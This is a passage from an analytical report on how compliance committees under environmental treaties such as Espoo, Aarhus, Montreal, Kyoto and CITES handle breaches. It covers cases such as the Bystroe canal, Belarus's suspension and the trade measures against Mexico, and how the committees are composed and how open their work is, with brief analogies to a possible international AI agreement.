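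The possible gains are also modest. A state that wants a project stopped may get only a recommendation that the other state receive advice. Under some procedures, the complainant cannot even attend the later discussions. South Africa's case was especially discouraging because some committee members objected that its complaint did not name the governments concerned, even though South Africa had sent it to all fifteen of them.

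The study did not test these explanations against one another, and its interviews covered only the Paris negotiations. But the concentration of cases under Espoo fits the points about harm and evidence. A government knows whether its neighbour consulted it, and it has a strong interest in complaining if the neighbour did not.

The fear of political misuse is harder to assess. In April 2023 Belarus complained that Poland had not followed the Espoo procedure when it built a border barrier through the Białowieża Forest, a World Heritage Site that the two countries share. Poland answered that the convention did not cover the barrier and that national security allowed Polish law to take precedence. It relied on Article 2(8), which preserves national laws protecting information whose release would harm security or commercial secrecy. The committee asked Poland to explain its security reasons in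 detail.

EU governments have since objected to the committee's findings on Poland. The Council of the European Union's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2026) records their view that Article 2(8) covers such projects, which they consider necessary against "military and hybrid threats". Belarus, itself the subject of an earlier complaint by Lithuania, may well have had political motives. But a wall through an ancient forest can also harm a neighbour's environment, so a committee could not sensibly reject the complaint on motive alone.

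### Romania, Ukraine and the Bystroe canal

The longest Espoo dispute began when Ukraine decided to reopen a shipping route through the Bystroe channel, in its part of the Danube Delta. The delta is a protected wetland that Ukraine shares with Romania. Most of the early history below comes from UNECE's *Report of the Meeting of the Parties to the Convention* (2008).

Romania learned of the plan in 2002 and asked several times for a proper notification. Ukraine sent some diplomatic notes but did not follow the convention's procedure, because it thought the canal was unlikely to cause significant harm across the border. It approved the first phase in April 2004 and started work in May. Romania complained to the committee on 26 May. It received the environmental assessment only in August, although the assessment was supposed to inform the April decision.

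The two governments disagreed about a scientific question, and Espoo has a separate procedure for such disputes. In August 2004 Romania asked for an inquiry commission, a panel of experts that decides whether a project is likely to cause significant cross-border harm. The committee may not consider a matter while an inquiry is under way, so it put the complaint aside. The commission took until July 2006 to conclude, unanimously, that significant harm was likely. The Ukrainian group Environment-People-Law notes that Ukraine had meanwhile built dams at the channel's mouth and opened it to ships.

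Once the commission gave its opinion, Ukraine should have notified Romania immediately. Romania sent five diplomatic notes in the second half of 2006 without receiving a notification, and complained again in January 2007. Ukraine's notification arrived in April, nine months after the opinion, and was incomplete.

In June 2007 the committee heard both governments. Each could respond to the other's presentation, so Romania had a larger role than complainants have under some other treaties. The committee wanted to know whether Ukraine had already made its final decision on the second phase. Ukraine said it had not, because the final decision was a local construction permit. The committee accepted this, although it found Ukraine's approval system extremely complicated and the documents inconsistent.

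The committee sent both sides its draft findings in November. It had concluded that Ukraine could still avoid a breach over the second phase if it consulted Romania before the final decision. Ukraine took the decision on 28 December without completing the consultations. The committee finalized its findings on 17 January 2008 without knowing this, and had to revise them when it learned of the decision three weeks later.

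The governing body met in Bucharest that May, four years after Romania's first complaint. Ukraine promised at the meeting to repeal the decision, and had invited the committee to visit the site. The governing body declared Ukraine in breach and issued a caution that would take effect on 31 October unless Ukraine stopped the works, repealed the decision and took steps to comply. It also agreed to pay for an independent review of Ukrainian law, which shows that a complaint by a rival government can still lead to help.

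The case did not lead to quick compliance. According to the Council of Europe (2012), Romania could not find out how deep Ukraine was dredging, and it sent the committee reports from the Ukrainian media. In September 2009 the committee found Ukraine still in breach on both phases of the project.

Relations improved much later. In November 2022 the two countries signed an agreement on applying the convention to cross-border projects. Ukrinform's *Ukraine, Romania sign deal on implementation of Espoo Convention* describes it as the first stage of a plan the committee had drawn up for Ukraine. In 2023 Ukraine sent Romania an environmental assessment for a new version of the project, and Romania consulted its public. That September the committee acknowledged these steps and the difficulties of the war, but concluded that Ukraine was still not in compliance.

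Three months later, at the governing body's meeting in Geneva, Ukraine's environment minister announced that the dispute was over, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine and Romania resolve 20-year dispute over Danube-Black Sea canal* (2023). This was the accused government's own account. The Parties could not close that meeting in 2023. When they resumed a year later, they still had no consensus on its decisions and prepared to vote, according to the Council of the European Union's *Espoo Convention* (2024). It is unclear what they decided about the canal.

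The complaint gave Romania an official finding and probably a stronger position in the later negotiations. It did not stop the first phase of the works, and the two years of inquiry gave Ukraine time to build. A rule that suspended the works during an inquiry would have helped Romania more than a faster committee would have. The committee thought Ukraine should have suspended the works, but had to infer this from the convention's purpose because the text did not clearly require it.

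### Why self-referral is rare, and when it pays

A Party usually knows more about its own breach than anyone else, but reporting it carries a stigma and gives up the chance that nobody will notice. In 2008 the Espoo Convention's governing body encouraged Parties to bring their own problems to the committee. Apparently none did in the next fifteen years, since the nine numbered submissions match the nine complaints by one Party about another.

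The offer of help gives a Party little incentive to report its own non-compliance if it can get the same help by waiting for the committee or another Party to start the case. At the same 2008 meeting, Armenia was promised a consultant to help rewrite its environmental law, although the committee had opened the case itself. Ukraine got its legal review after a complaint by Romania.

Self-referral becomes more attractive when money depends on it, as it did for Russia under the Montreal Protocol, or when a reporting deadline is approaching. Suppose Sandria realizes in March that it will exceed its import limit for the year. If its next annual report will reveal the excess anyway, staying silent would delay discovery by only a few months. By coming forward, it could explain the cause, propose its own timetable and perhaps avoid a complaint from a neighbour or a harsher decision later. If Sandria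 could hide the imports, a promise of friendly treatment might not be enough to make it come forward.

### Asking for advice without admitting a breach

The Water Convention has an alternative advisory procedure for governments that want help without the stigma of alleged non-compliance. A Party can ask the committee about its own difficulties or its dealings with another country. Under the rules, a request "shall not be regarded as alleging non-compliance". The committee can give legal and technical advice, help write an action plan and invite progress reports, but it cannot use the procedure to recommend a caution or a suspension of rights.

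*The Advisory Procedure in Non-Compliance Procedures* points out that this protection has a gap, because nothing prevents the committee from using what it learns to open an ordinary case on its own initiative. A government with something serious to hide would therefore still have reason to avoid the procedure.

The procedure's first use was closer to a complaint than a request for help. In November 2019 Montenegro wrote to the secretariat about small hydropower plants that Albania planned on the Cijevna (Cem in Albanian), which flows from Albania into Montenegro. Montenegro did not make clear which procedure it wanted. The committee treated the letter as a request for advice, but left open the possibility of a formal case, and invited Albania to take part. Albania agreed in January 2020.

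The committee held several sessions with the two governments. Albania suggested using a commission on shared waters that the countries had set up under a 2018 agreement, and the committee proposed a joint technical group within it. The committee delivered its advice in March 2021, sixteen months after Montenegro's letter. There was too little monitoring data to confirm or rule out that the plants would together cause harm across the border. The committee advised the countries to monitor the river jointly and exchange information. They sent a first progress report in May and were working on the technical group.

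Montenegro had also filed an Espoo complaint about the same plants in September 2019. Albania replied that it was complying with the convention, and the Espoo case was still open after the Water Convention's committee had given its advice. The advisory route produced cooperation sooner, which is encouraging for a dispute where neither side had enough data. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the Espoo committee had to decide whether Albania had broken the treaty, while the Water Convention's committee could leave the main factual question unanswered. A technical group is also only a first step and doesn't show that the river was better protected.

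Other committees give similar advice. The one under the Protocol on Water and Health, a related treaty, has handled seven consultations. The Aarhus committee has received requests for advice from Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, although its rules did not originally mention an advisory role. Governments seem willing to ask questions when doing so does not mean admitting non-compliance.

### Do automatic triggers work better?

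Automatic triggers produce far more cases than complaints between Parties do. The Paris committee opened 171 cases over missing NDCs at a single meeting, while all the environmental treaties together have had twelve complaints between Parties in more than thirty years. An automatic rule also treats powerful countries the same as others, and no government has to accuse another.

But these automatic triggers suit duties that are easy to check, such as sending a report by a certain date. They would have missed the Bystroe canal, because the secretariat had no list of projects that Ukraine should have told Romania about. Somebody had to notice the works and argue that they mattered. A committee with discretion can also drop a case that no longer makes sense. In 2023, the Espoo committee closed a case it had opened about a planned tourist complex in Ukraine's Svydovets mountains, because the developer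 had not gone ahead.

The larger number of cases does not prove that automatic triggers improve compliance. Most late climate plans would probably have arrived anyway, and no treaty has used both kinds of trigger for the same obligation. Espoo allows a limited comparison of two discretionary routes. In 2008 its governing body endorsed findings against Armenia, in a case the committee had opened itself, and against Ukraine, in a case Romania had brought. Both countries were offered legal help. Fifteen years later Armenia's new law still had fundamental deficiencies, and Ukraine was still in breach. Two cases cannot show whether a less confrontational start generally leads to faster compliance, but Armenia's case shows that it does not guarantee it.

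Under an AI agreement, a case could open automatically when a government failed to submit a required safety report. The agreement would need another trigger for a report that arrived on time but left out a dangerous model. Other governments would probably be reluctant to make an accusation, especially if they had learned of the model through espionage and did not want to reveal how.

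## What can be done when a state remains in breach?

A committee can usually offer advice and ask for a plan on its own authority, but under most treaties only the governing body can issue a caution or suspend a state's rights. Suspension has a mixed record. In 2023, Mexico rewrote a rejected conservation plan within seventeen days of a call for other countries to stop trading protected species with it. Belarus lost a few minor privileges under the Aarhus Convention in 2022 and left the treaty that October.

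### Who decides each measure

The Aarhus committee's rules, Decision I/7 (reproduced in UNECE, 2021), divide the powers to respond to a breach according to the severity of the measure. The committee can give advice and arrange help after consulting the Party. It needs the Party's agreement to make recommendations or to request a plan with a timetable and progress reports. The governing body can take all of these measures without the Party's agreement, and only it can declare a breach, issue a caution or suspend rights.

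| Measure | Who decides under Aarhus | Party's consent | Other treaties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and help in finding support | Committee or governing body | Not needed, but the committee must consult the Party | The Paris committee can offer both |
| Money for an action plan | Not listed separately | – | Basel: the head of the secretariat, on the committee's advice |
| Action plan and progress reports | Committee or governing body | Needed only if the committee asks | Kyoto's enforcement branch could require a plan; the Paris committee can only recommend one |
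| Formal declaration of breach | Governing body | Not needed | Kyoto's enforcement branch issued its own; the Paris committee can only state facts about missing documents and absences |
| Caution | Governing body | Not needed | The same under the Montreal Protocol and the Water Convention |
| Suspension of rights | Governing body | Not needed | Kyoto: the enforcement branch; Paris and Rotterdam: not available |
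| Suspension of trade | Not available | – | Montreal: the governing body; CITES: usually a committee of governments, by recommendation |

A case moves faster when the government consents to the committee's recommendations. If it refuses, it may not hear from the Parties for a long time, because the Aarhus governing body meets every four years. A draft decision in 2021 called on Parties found in breach to accept the committee's recommendations directly. The Council of the EU's *Aarhus Convention and PRTR Protocol* (2021) shows that the EU wanted to add "where appropriate", which would have made refusal easier.

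Consensus also shields reluctant governments. According to the Council of the EU, the Aarhus Parties had held only two formal votes by the end of 2025. One was about Belarus, and the other re-elected the Special Rapporteur on environmental defenders.

Governing bodies do not always work through the measures in order. *The New Generation of Environmental Non-Compliance Procedures and the Question of Legitimacy* notes that the Montreal Parties often combine an offer of help with a caution. It also reports that the Aarhus bodies used recommendations in 41 per cent of cases, and that the governing body had issued only one caution by 2019. The Aarhus Parties have suspended Belarus's privileges and the Montreal Parties have suspended North Korea's trade in HCFCs, so the chapter's conclusion that Parties to the older treaties have refrained from harsh measures no longer holds. The written rules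 of the newest procedures still provide for milder measures than those of the older ones.

### Paying a Party to repair its breach

Assistance is an odd consequence for a breach, because a government that has broken the rules can receive money that an equally poor but compliant one does not. The Basel Convention limits this problem by paying only for work to correct the breach. To qualify for its implementation fund, a Party must have a case before the committee and write a compliance action plan that the committee approves. The fund then pays for activities in that plan.

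Suppose Sandria has stopped reporting its shipments of hazardous waste. Its plan could include training for the officials who compile the figures, and the fund could pay for it. The cases the secretariat brought concerned missing national reports or a failure to name the authorities responsible for the treaty, so much of the money probably went to basic administration.

The Basel Convention lists nine Parties that have used the fund: Bhutan, Cabo Verde, the Central African Republic, Eritrea, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia, Oman, Swaziland (now Eswatini) and Togo. Oman, an oil exporter, is much richer than the others, which suggests that access depended more on having an approved plan than on poverty.

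Colombia, Japan, Norway and Switzerland paid for this work. Their total contribution is unclear, and the Parties promised help only "subject to the availability of resources". According to InforMEA, a UN information service on environmental treaties, the fund gets its money through a trust fund that also supports training, regional centres, delegates' travel and emergencies. Its support is therefore far less certain than that of the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund.

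In 2011 the Parties let the committee allocate the money directly, but since 2013 it has instead made recommendations to the Executive Secretary, who heads the secretariat. A committee that both approves the plan and awards the grant can respond faster, but it also has some interest in calling its own projects a success.

### Belarus and Ecohome

The Aarhus committee began examining the persecution of environmental campaigners in Belarus in 2014, according to UN News' *Belarus*. Ecohome was one of the groups that kept it informed. Writing on the group's behalf, Mahonov (2017) explained in *Belarus, Aarhus Convention incompliance case and the state policy* that a non-binding procedure might still work because the government cared about its image and, as a recipient of international funding for environmental programmes, needed to answer the committee.

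That influence probably weakened after the disputed presidential election of August 2020, when the government began a wide crackdown on civil society. In July 2021 the justice ministry demanded proof of Ecohome's legal address and a list of its members. Bechtel (2021) reports in *EU and Belarus politics overshadow Aarhus meeting of the Parties* that Ecohome sent more than 1,000 pages, which the ministry considered insufficient. DeSmog's *Belarus Chastised for Persecuting Environmental Defenders* (2021) reports that the ministry also accused Ecohome of dealing with unregistered organisations. The committee warned Belarus to reconsider, but on 31 August the Supreme Court confirmed Ecohome's dissolution.

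In October the committee reported an "egregious" lack of due process. Ecohome had been taking part in the committee's follow-up on Belarus, and the committee called silencing such a group "a particularly flagrant case of non-compliance". It recommended that the governing body consider suspending Belarus's special rights and privileges if the situation did not improve.

The governing body, meeting in Geneva that month, considered two versions of the decision. Both gave Belarus until 1 December to cancel the dissolution. Under the first, suspension would follow automatically if Belarus missed that deadline, while the second postponed the decision on whether to suspend. The Council of the EU preferred the first because it attached a clear consequence to the breach.

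Three days of negotiation produced many compromise proposals but no agreement. The Council of the EU records that Belarus refused to commit to reinstating Ecohome. On 21 October the Parties voted 37 to 4 for the suspension. Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan voted with Belarus, and Moldova abstained. Belarus's environment minister, Andrei Khudyk, called the decision "unfounded and politically motivated".

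Belarus's suspension took effect on 1 February 2022. It could no longer sit on the treaty's steering group, chair its other bodies or host its meetings, according to Motolko.help's *Belarus was deprived of rights under the international environmental convention*. Belarus kept its vote and remained bound by all its obligations.

On 18 July President Lukashenko signed a decree to leave the convention. The government notified the United Nations on 26 July, and the withdrawal took effect on 24 October, according to the United Nations' *Belarus* (2022). BelTA's *Belarus to withdraw from Aarhus Convention* (2022), a state news agency report, blamed the withdrawal on "a biased and discriminatory attitude and pressure from the governing bodies of the convention".

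Belarus probably left more because of the public vote against it than because it could no longer chair a meeting, and a declaration of breach alone might have had the same effect. By then, its relations with most of the other Parties had also collapsed over its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which was unrelated to Ecohome.

Supporters of the convention disagreed about how much was lost when Belarus withdrew. European ECO Forum's *NGO Statement on Belarus' Withdrawal from the Aarhus Convention* (2022) defended the suspension as a last resort but called the withdrawal inexcusable and asked Belarus to reconsider. In BlueLink's *Minsk quits Aarhus*, Magdolna Toth-Nagy, an expert on public participation, acknowledged that the exit raised legitimate concerns but called it good news otherwise, because Belarus had obstructed the treaty and sometimes persuaded other countries to help.

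The Belarusian public lost the most, because people there can no longer complain to the committee about new breaches or ask the Special Rapporteur for protection. Arnika's *three years later* (2025), a presentation from an event held by environmental groups, says that national law still provides for access to information, participation and justice, but that people are afraid to use it. The authorities have declared most of the groups' materials extremist. The presentation also says that Belarus wrote some of the committee's findings on access to information into its law in 2024, two years after leaving. Some of the committee's advice therefore worked better than the penalty.

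### Mexico and the wildlife trade

CITES, the 1973 treaty on trade in endangered species, uses suspension far more readily. It requires permits for international trade in listed animals and plants. When a country persistently fails to comply, the Standing Committee, a group of governments that acts between the full conferences, can recommend that all Parties stop trading with it in some or all of the listed species. The recommendation is not binding, but the treaty lets every Party apply stricter rules than it requires, so importing countries can legally follow the recommendation.

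Mexico's case concerned the totoaba, a large fish from the Gulf of California. CITES has banned commercial trade in wild totoaba since the 1970s, but smugglers sell its swim bladders in China at very high prices. The nets that catch totoaba also drown the vaquita, a small porpoise found only in the Gulf, and about ten vaquitas remain.

The Parties had been pressing Mexico for years to stop the illegal fishing and smuggling. In November 2022 the Standing Committee asked Mexico for a compliance action plan with deadlines and milestones by 28 February 2023, and decided in advance what would happen if the plan was inadequate. Mexico sent a plan on time, but the secretariat judged it too weak. On 27 March the secretariat published a recommendation that all Parties suspend commercial trade with Mexico in every CITES-listed species.

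This affected exporters who had nothing to do with totoaba, such as sellers of crocodile leather. The Mexican government complained of unfair treatment, but it also held talks with the secretariat and revised the plan. The secretariat accepted the new version and withdrew the recommendation on 13 April.

The penalty clearly produced a better plan, but whether it protected the vaquita is much less clear. A government can rewrite a plan in two weeks, but it needs years to control a fishery where smugglers pay well. The Standing Committee continued to review Mexico's progress after trade resumed.

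### When does suspension have force?

A government facing suspension can comply, stay in breach and accept the penalty, or leave the treaty. Suppose that Sandria's government would lose 10 by complying, counting both money and political trouble. If it would lose 15 from suspension and 6 from leaving, it leaves. If it would lose 20 from leaving but only 3 from suspension, it stays in breach. It complies only when suspension and leaving would each bring a loss greater than 10.

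To be effective, a suspension must take away a right that the government values. Belarus lost privileges that few governments would miss, and to regain them it had to reinstate a group it had just dissolved. Mexico stood to lose exports and had only to improve a plan. Greece and the other countries that Kyoto's enforcement branch suspended from emissions trading could also fix their problems fairly easily.

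To keep a state in breach from leaving, membership must also be worth more to it than freedom from the obligation. The Aarhus Convention lets any Party leave on about three months' notice once it has been a member for three years, and Belarus faced no trade barrier after it left. Leaving CITES would have helped Mexico much less, because Parties must demand comparable documents from countries outside the treaty. Canada could leave the Kyoto Protocol without losing anything it valued as much as escaping its target.

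Suspending the right must also not undermine the treaty's purpose. The Aarhus Parties could hardly have suspended Belarusians' right to complain, because that would have punished the people the treaty protects. Similarly, cutting off money to convert a factory can leave it running as before. In an AI agreement, suspending access to advanced chips might meet this condition, but suspending warnings about dangerous incidents would make other countries less safe too.

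Instead of leaving, a powerful Party can stay and weaken the procedure. Barritt and Leino-Sandberg interpret the behaviour of the EU and the United Kingdom at the 2025 Aarhus meeting in this way, and argue that leaving would have damaged them politically. Discouraging Parties from leaving can therefore increase the pressure on the committee.

### Do penalties discourage honesty and membership?

Penalties may keep countries out of a treaty, as the Paris negotiators feared, and may also discourage honest reporting. North Korea lost its HCFC trade because of figures it had reported itself, and another government could conclude that it would be better off reporting less. *The New Generation of Environmental Non-Compliance Procedures and the Question of Legitimacy* discusses the work of the legal scholar Savaşan, who accepts that punitive measures can deter breaches but thinks they can also undermine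 the procedure's legitimacy.

There is little evidence on how penalties affect membership. The Aarhus Convention had 47 Parties when they voted to suspend Belarus's privileges and 48 four years later, even though Belarus had left, so the vote did not stop others from joining. But the penalty was mild, and a country considering membership had little reason to expect that it would be penalized.

The worry about honesty is more serious, though it depends on where the information comes from. A government gains little by keeping quiet if the public can complain, as under Aarhus, or if reviewers check its figures, as under Kyoto. A treaty that relies on unchecked national reports is much more vulnerable to concealment, and it should treat silence more harshly than an admitted breach. CITES does this to some extent. Its Standing Committee can recommend a trade suspension against a country that fails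 to submit annual reports for three years in a row without good reason. The Montreal Parties likewise threatened to cut funding over missing baselines, while Israel kept all its rights after referring itself.

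## Who sits on the committees, and how much of their work is public?

Government officials sit on many compliance committees, including some whose members are meant to serve as individuals. The Aarhus Convention does the most to separate its committee from governments, partly by letting environmental groups nominate members. Most of the committees discuss individual countries in private, but they differ in what they publish afterwards. The Montreal Protocol's committee names the countries and publishes their figures, while the Paris Agreement's committee has mostly left out the names.

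### The main rules

Most of the committees divide their seats among the UN's five regional groups of member states: Africa, Asia-Pacific, Eastern Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Western Europe and others.

| Committee | Size | Seats by region | Who serves, and who nominates | If consensus fails | Conflicts of interest | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal | 10 | 2 per group | States, usually put forward by their regional group | The procedure has no voting rule | A Party involved in a case may not help draft the recommendation | For members, UN bodies and invited governments |
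| Kyoto enforcement branch | 10, with alternates | 1 per group, 1 small island state, 2 industrialized and 2 developing Parties | Individuals, nominated by Parties | Three-quarters, including a majority of each bloc | Members must avoid real or apparent conflicts | Open and broadcast, but closed for cases when the branch decides |
| Paris | 12, with alternates | 2 per group, 1 small island state, 1 least developed country | Individuals, nominated by groups of Parties | Three-quarters | The committee's own rules of procedure cover them | Open, but closed for individual cases |
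| Aarhus | 9 (originally 8) | No fixed seats | Individuals, nominated by Parties, signatories or environmental groups | The report gives every member's view | Declaration of impartiality | Open, but closed for drafting and secrets |
| Basel | 15 | 3 per group | Individuals, nominated by Parties | Two-thirds, with at least eight votes | The Party concerned may not help draft the recommendation | Closed for individual cases unless the Party and the committee agree otherwise |
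| Stockholm | 15 | Spread across the five groups | Individuals, nominated by Parties | – | Members must act objectively | – |

The dashes mark two Stockholm rules that the comparison leaves out.

### Montreal: a committee of governments

The Parties to the Montreal Protocol elect countries rather than individuals to their committee. Each country serves for two years and may serve a second consecutive term. UNEP's *Annex IV*, the 1992 version of the procedure, does not require expertise or independence. Each elected country chooses its own representative, although since 1998 the Parties have asked it to keep the same person for the whole term.

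All ten members attended the July 2026 meeting. Most sent officials who manage ozone policy at home, such as the heads of national ozone units. These officials know how customs data go wrong and can tell a plausible plan from a weak one. They may also avoid asking one another hard questions, because they could face similar questions themselves the next year.

The rule that keeps a Party from helping to draft the recommendation in its own case limits this risk. Azerbaijan had to step aside four days after its election because it and Saudi Arabia had missed a deadline for HFC baseline data. Their representatives left while the other eight members dealt with six late countries and Cabo Verde's excess consumption.

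Lebanon and Saudi Arabia also stayed out of Israel's case, although neither was involved in it. The Implementation Committee recorded their absence without giving a reason. The rule does not cover rivalries, alliances or trade ties, so each government has to decide for itself whether these should keep it out of a case.

### How one empty seat stopped the committee

A committee of states can work only if states agree on who should sit on it. At the governing body's meeting in Nairobi in November 2025, the Eastern European group had not agreed on a candidate for its open seat, so Czechia nominated itself. Russia objected that the Parties should elect only candidates nominated by their regional groups. But shortly before, Kazakhstan had nominated itself for the committee that runs the Multilateral Fund, and no one had objected.

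Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) lists 24 countries that supported Czechia. But the Parties did not want to break their habit of deciding by consensus, so they postponed the election of all five new members, including the four nobody had opposed.

The committee could not meet without its full membership, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 14 July 2026* (2026). The Parties filled the seats at a fifty-minute special meeting in Bangkok. UNEP's *Report of the Sixth Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2026) shows that Uzbekistan had withdrawn its candidacy and that the Eastern European group had agreed on Azerbaijan.

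The dispute did little damage because the committee still met that week, though after a larger meeting of the Parties instead of before it. But if the dispute had lasted until the autumn, nobody could have prepared the compliance decisions for the governing body's next meeting. A rule that kept members in place until the Parties elected their successors would have avoided this risk.

Other committees have had gaps in membership too. When the Parties to the Stockholm Convention, which restricts long-lasting toxic chemicals, elected their first committee in 2025, they made no decision on the Eastern European seats. In September 2025, two of the ten alternate seats on Kyoto's enforcement branch were vacant, and one member was serving only temporarily. Kyoto members whose terms have ended stay on until the Parties elect a successor (UNFCCC, 2025), so the branch could still finish Liechtenstein's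 case. All 24 seats on the Paris committee, including those for alternates, were filled by March 2026.

### Aarhus: members whom campaigners can nominate

The Parties to the Aarhus Convention elect individuals to its compliance committee. UNECE's *Decision I/7* (2004) requires candidates to have "high moral character" and recognized competence in the treaty's subject. Some members should also have legal experience, and no two may be nationals of the same state.

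Both governments and non-governmental organisations that promote environmental protection can nominate candidates, so a lawyer who has often criticised a government can stand without its support. But the Parties choose the members, by consensus or by secret ballot, so a candidate whom most governments distrust is unlikely to win.

The rules also protect members after the election. Each member must declare in a committee meeting that they will act impartially and conscientiously. A full term runs until the governing body's second ordinary meeting after the election, which is about eight years now that it meets every four years. A member therefore needs governments' votes much less often than a country on the Montreal committee does. If someone leaves early, the treaty's steering group appoints a replacement, but only with the committee's approval.

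Members are unpaid, which makes it harder to accuse them of working for the money but probably favours people whose employers give them time for the work.

The committee publicly opposed the UK and the EU in 2025, which suggests that these protections have some effect. A committee of governments might have found it harder to confront two such influential Parties.

### Kyoto: a vote that both blocs have to support

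Kyoto's enforcement branch could take rights away only from industrialized countries, but developing countries usually held six of its ten seats. In the negotiations, industrialized countries did not want developing countries to be able to outvote them.

UNFCCC (2005) sets out the quorum and voting rules. At least three-quarters of the members must be present, which means eight out of ten. They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a decision needs three-quarters of the votes cast, including a majority of the votes from members from industrialized Parties and a majority of the votes from members from developing Parties. Abstentions do not count as votes.

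Suppose the branch is voting on whether to suspend Sandria, an industrialized Party, from emissions trading. The branch has four members from industrialized Parties and six from developing ones.

| Who votes | In favour, all members | In favour, industrialized | In favour, developing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 8 of 10 | 2 of 4 | 6 of 6 | Sandria keeps its rights |
| All ten | 8 of 10 | 3 of 4 | 5 of 6 | Suspended |
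| Nine, as one industrialized member abstains | 8 of 9 | 2 of 3 | 6 of 6 | Suspended |
| Eight, as two developing members are absent | 6 of 8 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | Sandria keeps its rights |

In the first case, eight members want to suspend Sandria and two do not. The suspension fails because only two of the four industrialized members support it, which is not a majority of that bloc. Under a plain three-quarters rule, Sandria would have needed a third supporter to block it.

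The extra condition mostly protects the industrialized bloc, although it looks equal for both. When all ten members vote, any eight votes in favour must include at least four of the six developing-country members, which is already a majority of that bloc. The condition protects developing countries only when some of their members are absent or abstain, as in the last case. Attendance therefore matters more under this rule than under an ordinary majority vote.

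Two industrialized members could in principle have blocked every case against an industrialized Party. The branch still suspended Greece, Croatia and several others, probably because most of the faults were well documented and the members could rely on an expert review.

### What "personal capacity" means for an official

Members who serve in a *personal capacity* are supposed to use their own judgment rather than follow instructions from the government that nominated them, though that government may still employ them.

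The members listed on the Stockholm Convention's *Membership* page include a civil servant in Austria's environment ministry who also takes part in negotiations on the treaty, and a Brazilian diplomat who has often led Brazil's delegation to talks under it. Both know the treaty very well, but they also help to shape and defend their governments' policies on it, and their careers depend on those governments.

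Members can recuse themselves when their own country's case comes up, but this doesn't remove the conflict of interest when a new interpretation of the treaty affects every Party. An official from almost any Aarhus Party, for example, would have had a reason to resist the finding on the Brexit bill.

It is hard to tell whether officials protect their governments, because committee reports usually attribute comments to "one member" or "some members". This anonymity lets members speak freely, but it also prevents outsiders from seeing whether a member always argues for leniency towards the same countries.

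The pool of experts is also small. Three people who sat on Kyoto's enforcement branch in September 2025, Arne Riedel, Loredana Dallora and Derrick Oderson, were members or alternates of the Paris committee by March 2026. This overlap carries experience from one treaty to another, but it also gives a few people a lot of influence over how committees treat governments. Some of them also write about the subject. Christina Voigt co-wrote the 2024 article with Foster that praised committees for acting before harm occurs. She co-chairs the Paris committee, which gives her inside knowledge of the subject but also a stake in the article's conclusions.

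### Who can see a government's secrets?

A Party can give the Montreal committee information in confidence. The members must protect it and leave it out of their report, which anyone can obtain. If the information relates to a recommendation, any Party, but not the public, can ask the secretariat for it. The Party must then keep it confidential too.

Suppose Sandria exceeds its import limit because its navy needed coolant, and it sends the committee the navy's purchase records to explain the excess. The public will not see the records, but once the committee makes a related recommendation, Sandria's main military rival can request them, and Sandria has only the rival's promise to keep them secret. A careful government would send the total quantity of coolant and leave out any details about the ships.

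The Aarhus rules start from openness. The committee keeps nothing confidential unless one of three exceptions applies:

- The information falls under certain grounds for secrecy in the convention, such as national defence or commercial confidentiality, and someone provided it in confidence.
- A Party provided it in confidence when referring itself to the committee.
- It came from a person who fears punishment, persecution or harassment and asks for secrecy.

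Other Parties can request information under the first two exceptions if it relates to a recommendation. Only the third exception keeps information from every government, so the treaty protects the identity of a complainant who fears reprisals more strongly than it protects a defence ministry's information. A resident of Sandria must give the committee their name, because it rejects anonymous complaints, but the committee may not pass the name to Sandria if the resident has asked for secrecy out of fear of reprisals.

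Promises of confidentiality also don't stop one part of a government from withholding information from another. Somalia's ozone officials, for example, could not get import records from the country's intelligence agency, so they turned to the customs authorities instead.

### When observers have to leave

Observers admitted to a meeting can still see little of a committee's work. In March 2026 the Paris committee admitted observers but closed its discussions of individual Parties, systemic issues, the budget and its own report, along with part of the secretariat's briefing. Observers could stay for items such as gender, public education and the dates of later meetings. UNFCCC's *Report on the 16th meeting* (2026) records that only seven had registered, four from governments and three from intergovernmental organisations.

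The committee published its report about five weeks later. The report gives exact numbers of late plans and reports but does not name the countries, even in the one new case the committee opened. According to UN Climate Change, the committee's annual report for 2025 also listed difficulties that governments had described, without naming those governments.

The Kyoto Protocol's enforcement branch broadcast its meetings live and published recordings. However, UNFCCC's *Report on the meeting* (2025) shows that the branch heard Liechtenstein's representatives and resolved the country's case in a closed session. The branch then published its decision, including the country's name and the reasons.

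The Montreal committee does almost the reverse of the Paris committee, restricting attendance but publishing details of its cases. The July 2026 list of participants included no campaign groups or journalists, and Israel's delegates could attend only while presenting their own case. But the published report gives the countries that exceeded their limits, by how much, how they explained it and what the members asked them.

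### Does privacy make governments more honest?

The best argument for closed meetings is that they encourage candour. An official may admit in private that a database is useless or that another ministry refuses to cooperate, but hesitate to say so in front of reporters. Members can also ask a friendly country awkward questions without causing a diplomatic incident. Some facts, such as military purchases and companies' trade secrets, have to stay private for other reasons.

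Openness can put pressure on a government that would otherwise ignore the committee. It also lets other countries learn from mistakes and lets outsiders check whether the committee treats all countries alike. According to Handl, environment ministers from the UNECE region asked in 1993 for procedures that were both non-confrontational and transparent.

The Montreal Protocol committee's records suggest that countries will admit to problems, at least technical ones, even though the committee publishes the admissions under their names. Armenia's representative admitted to gaps in her country's past control of HFCs and to difficulty in tracking online sales. Belize asked to reduce its baseline by 67 per cent after finding that a unit conversion error had made its figure for 2021 about ten times too high. The correction will lower its future limits. Because the record is public, other ozone officers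 can check their own figures for the same error.

These governments had little to hide, so their honesty does not show that a country would speak as freely about a secret weapons programme. Publicity also has limits as a source of pressure. San Marino should have reported by July 2021 that it had a licensing system for HFCs. The Parties have named it publicly, and the secretariat has written to an address from which San Marino sends its data every year, but by July 2026 San Marino had not replied about the licensing system.

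For late reports and excess imports, private discussion followed by a detailed public report seems better than the Paris committee's practice of admitting observers but withholding the countries' names. The committee could change at least part of this practice when it reviews its procedures, which it has to do before making recommendations to the governing body for November 2027. It is already considering whether to give observers time to speak at its meetings.

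## Why do some committees have few cases, and why were others blocked for years?

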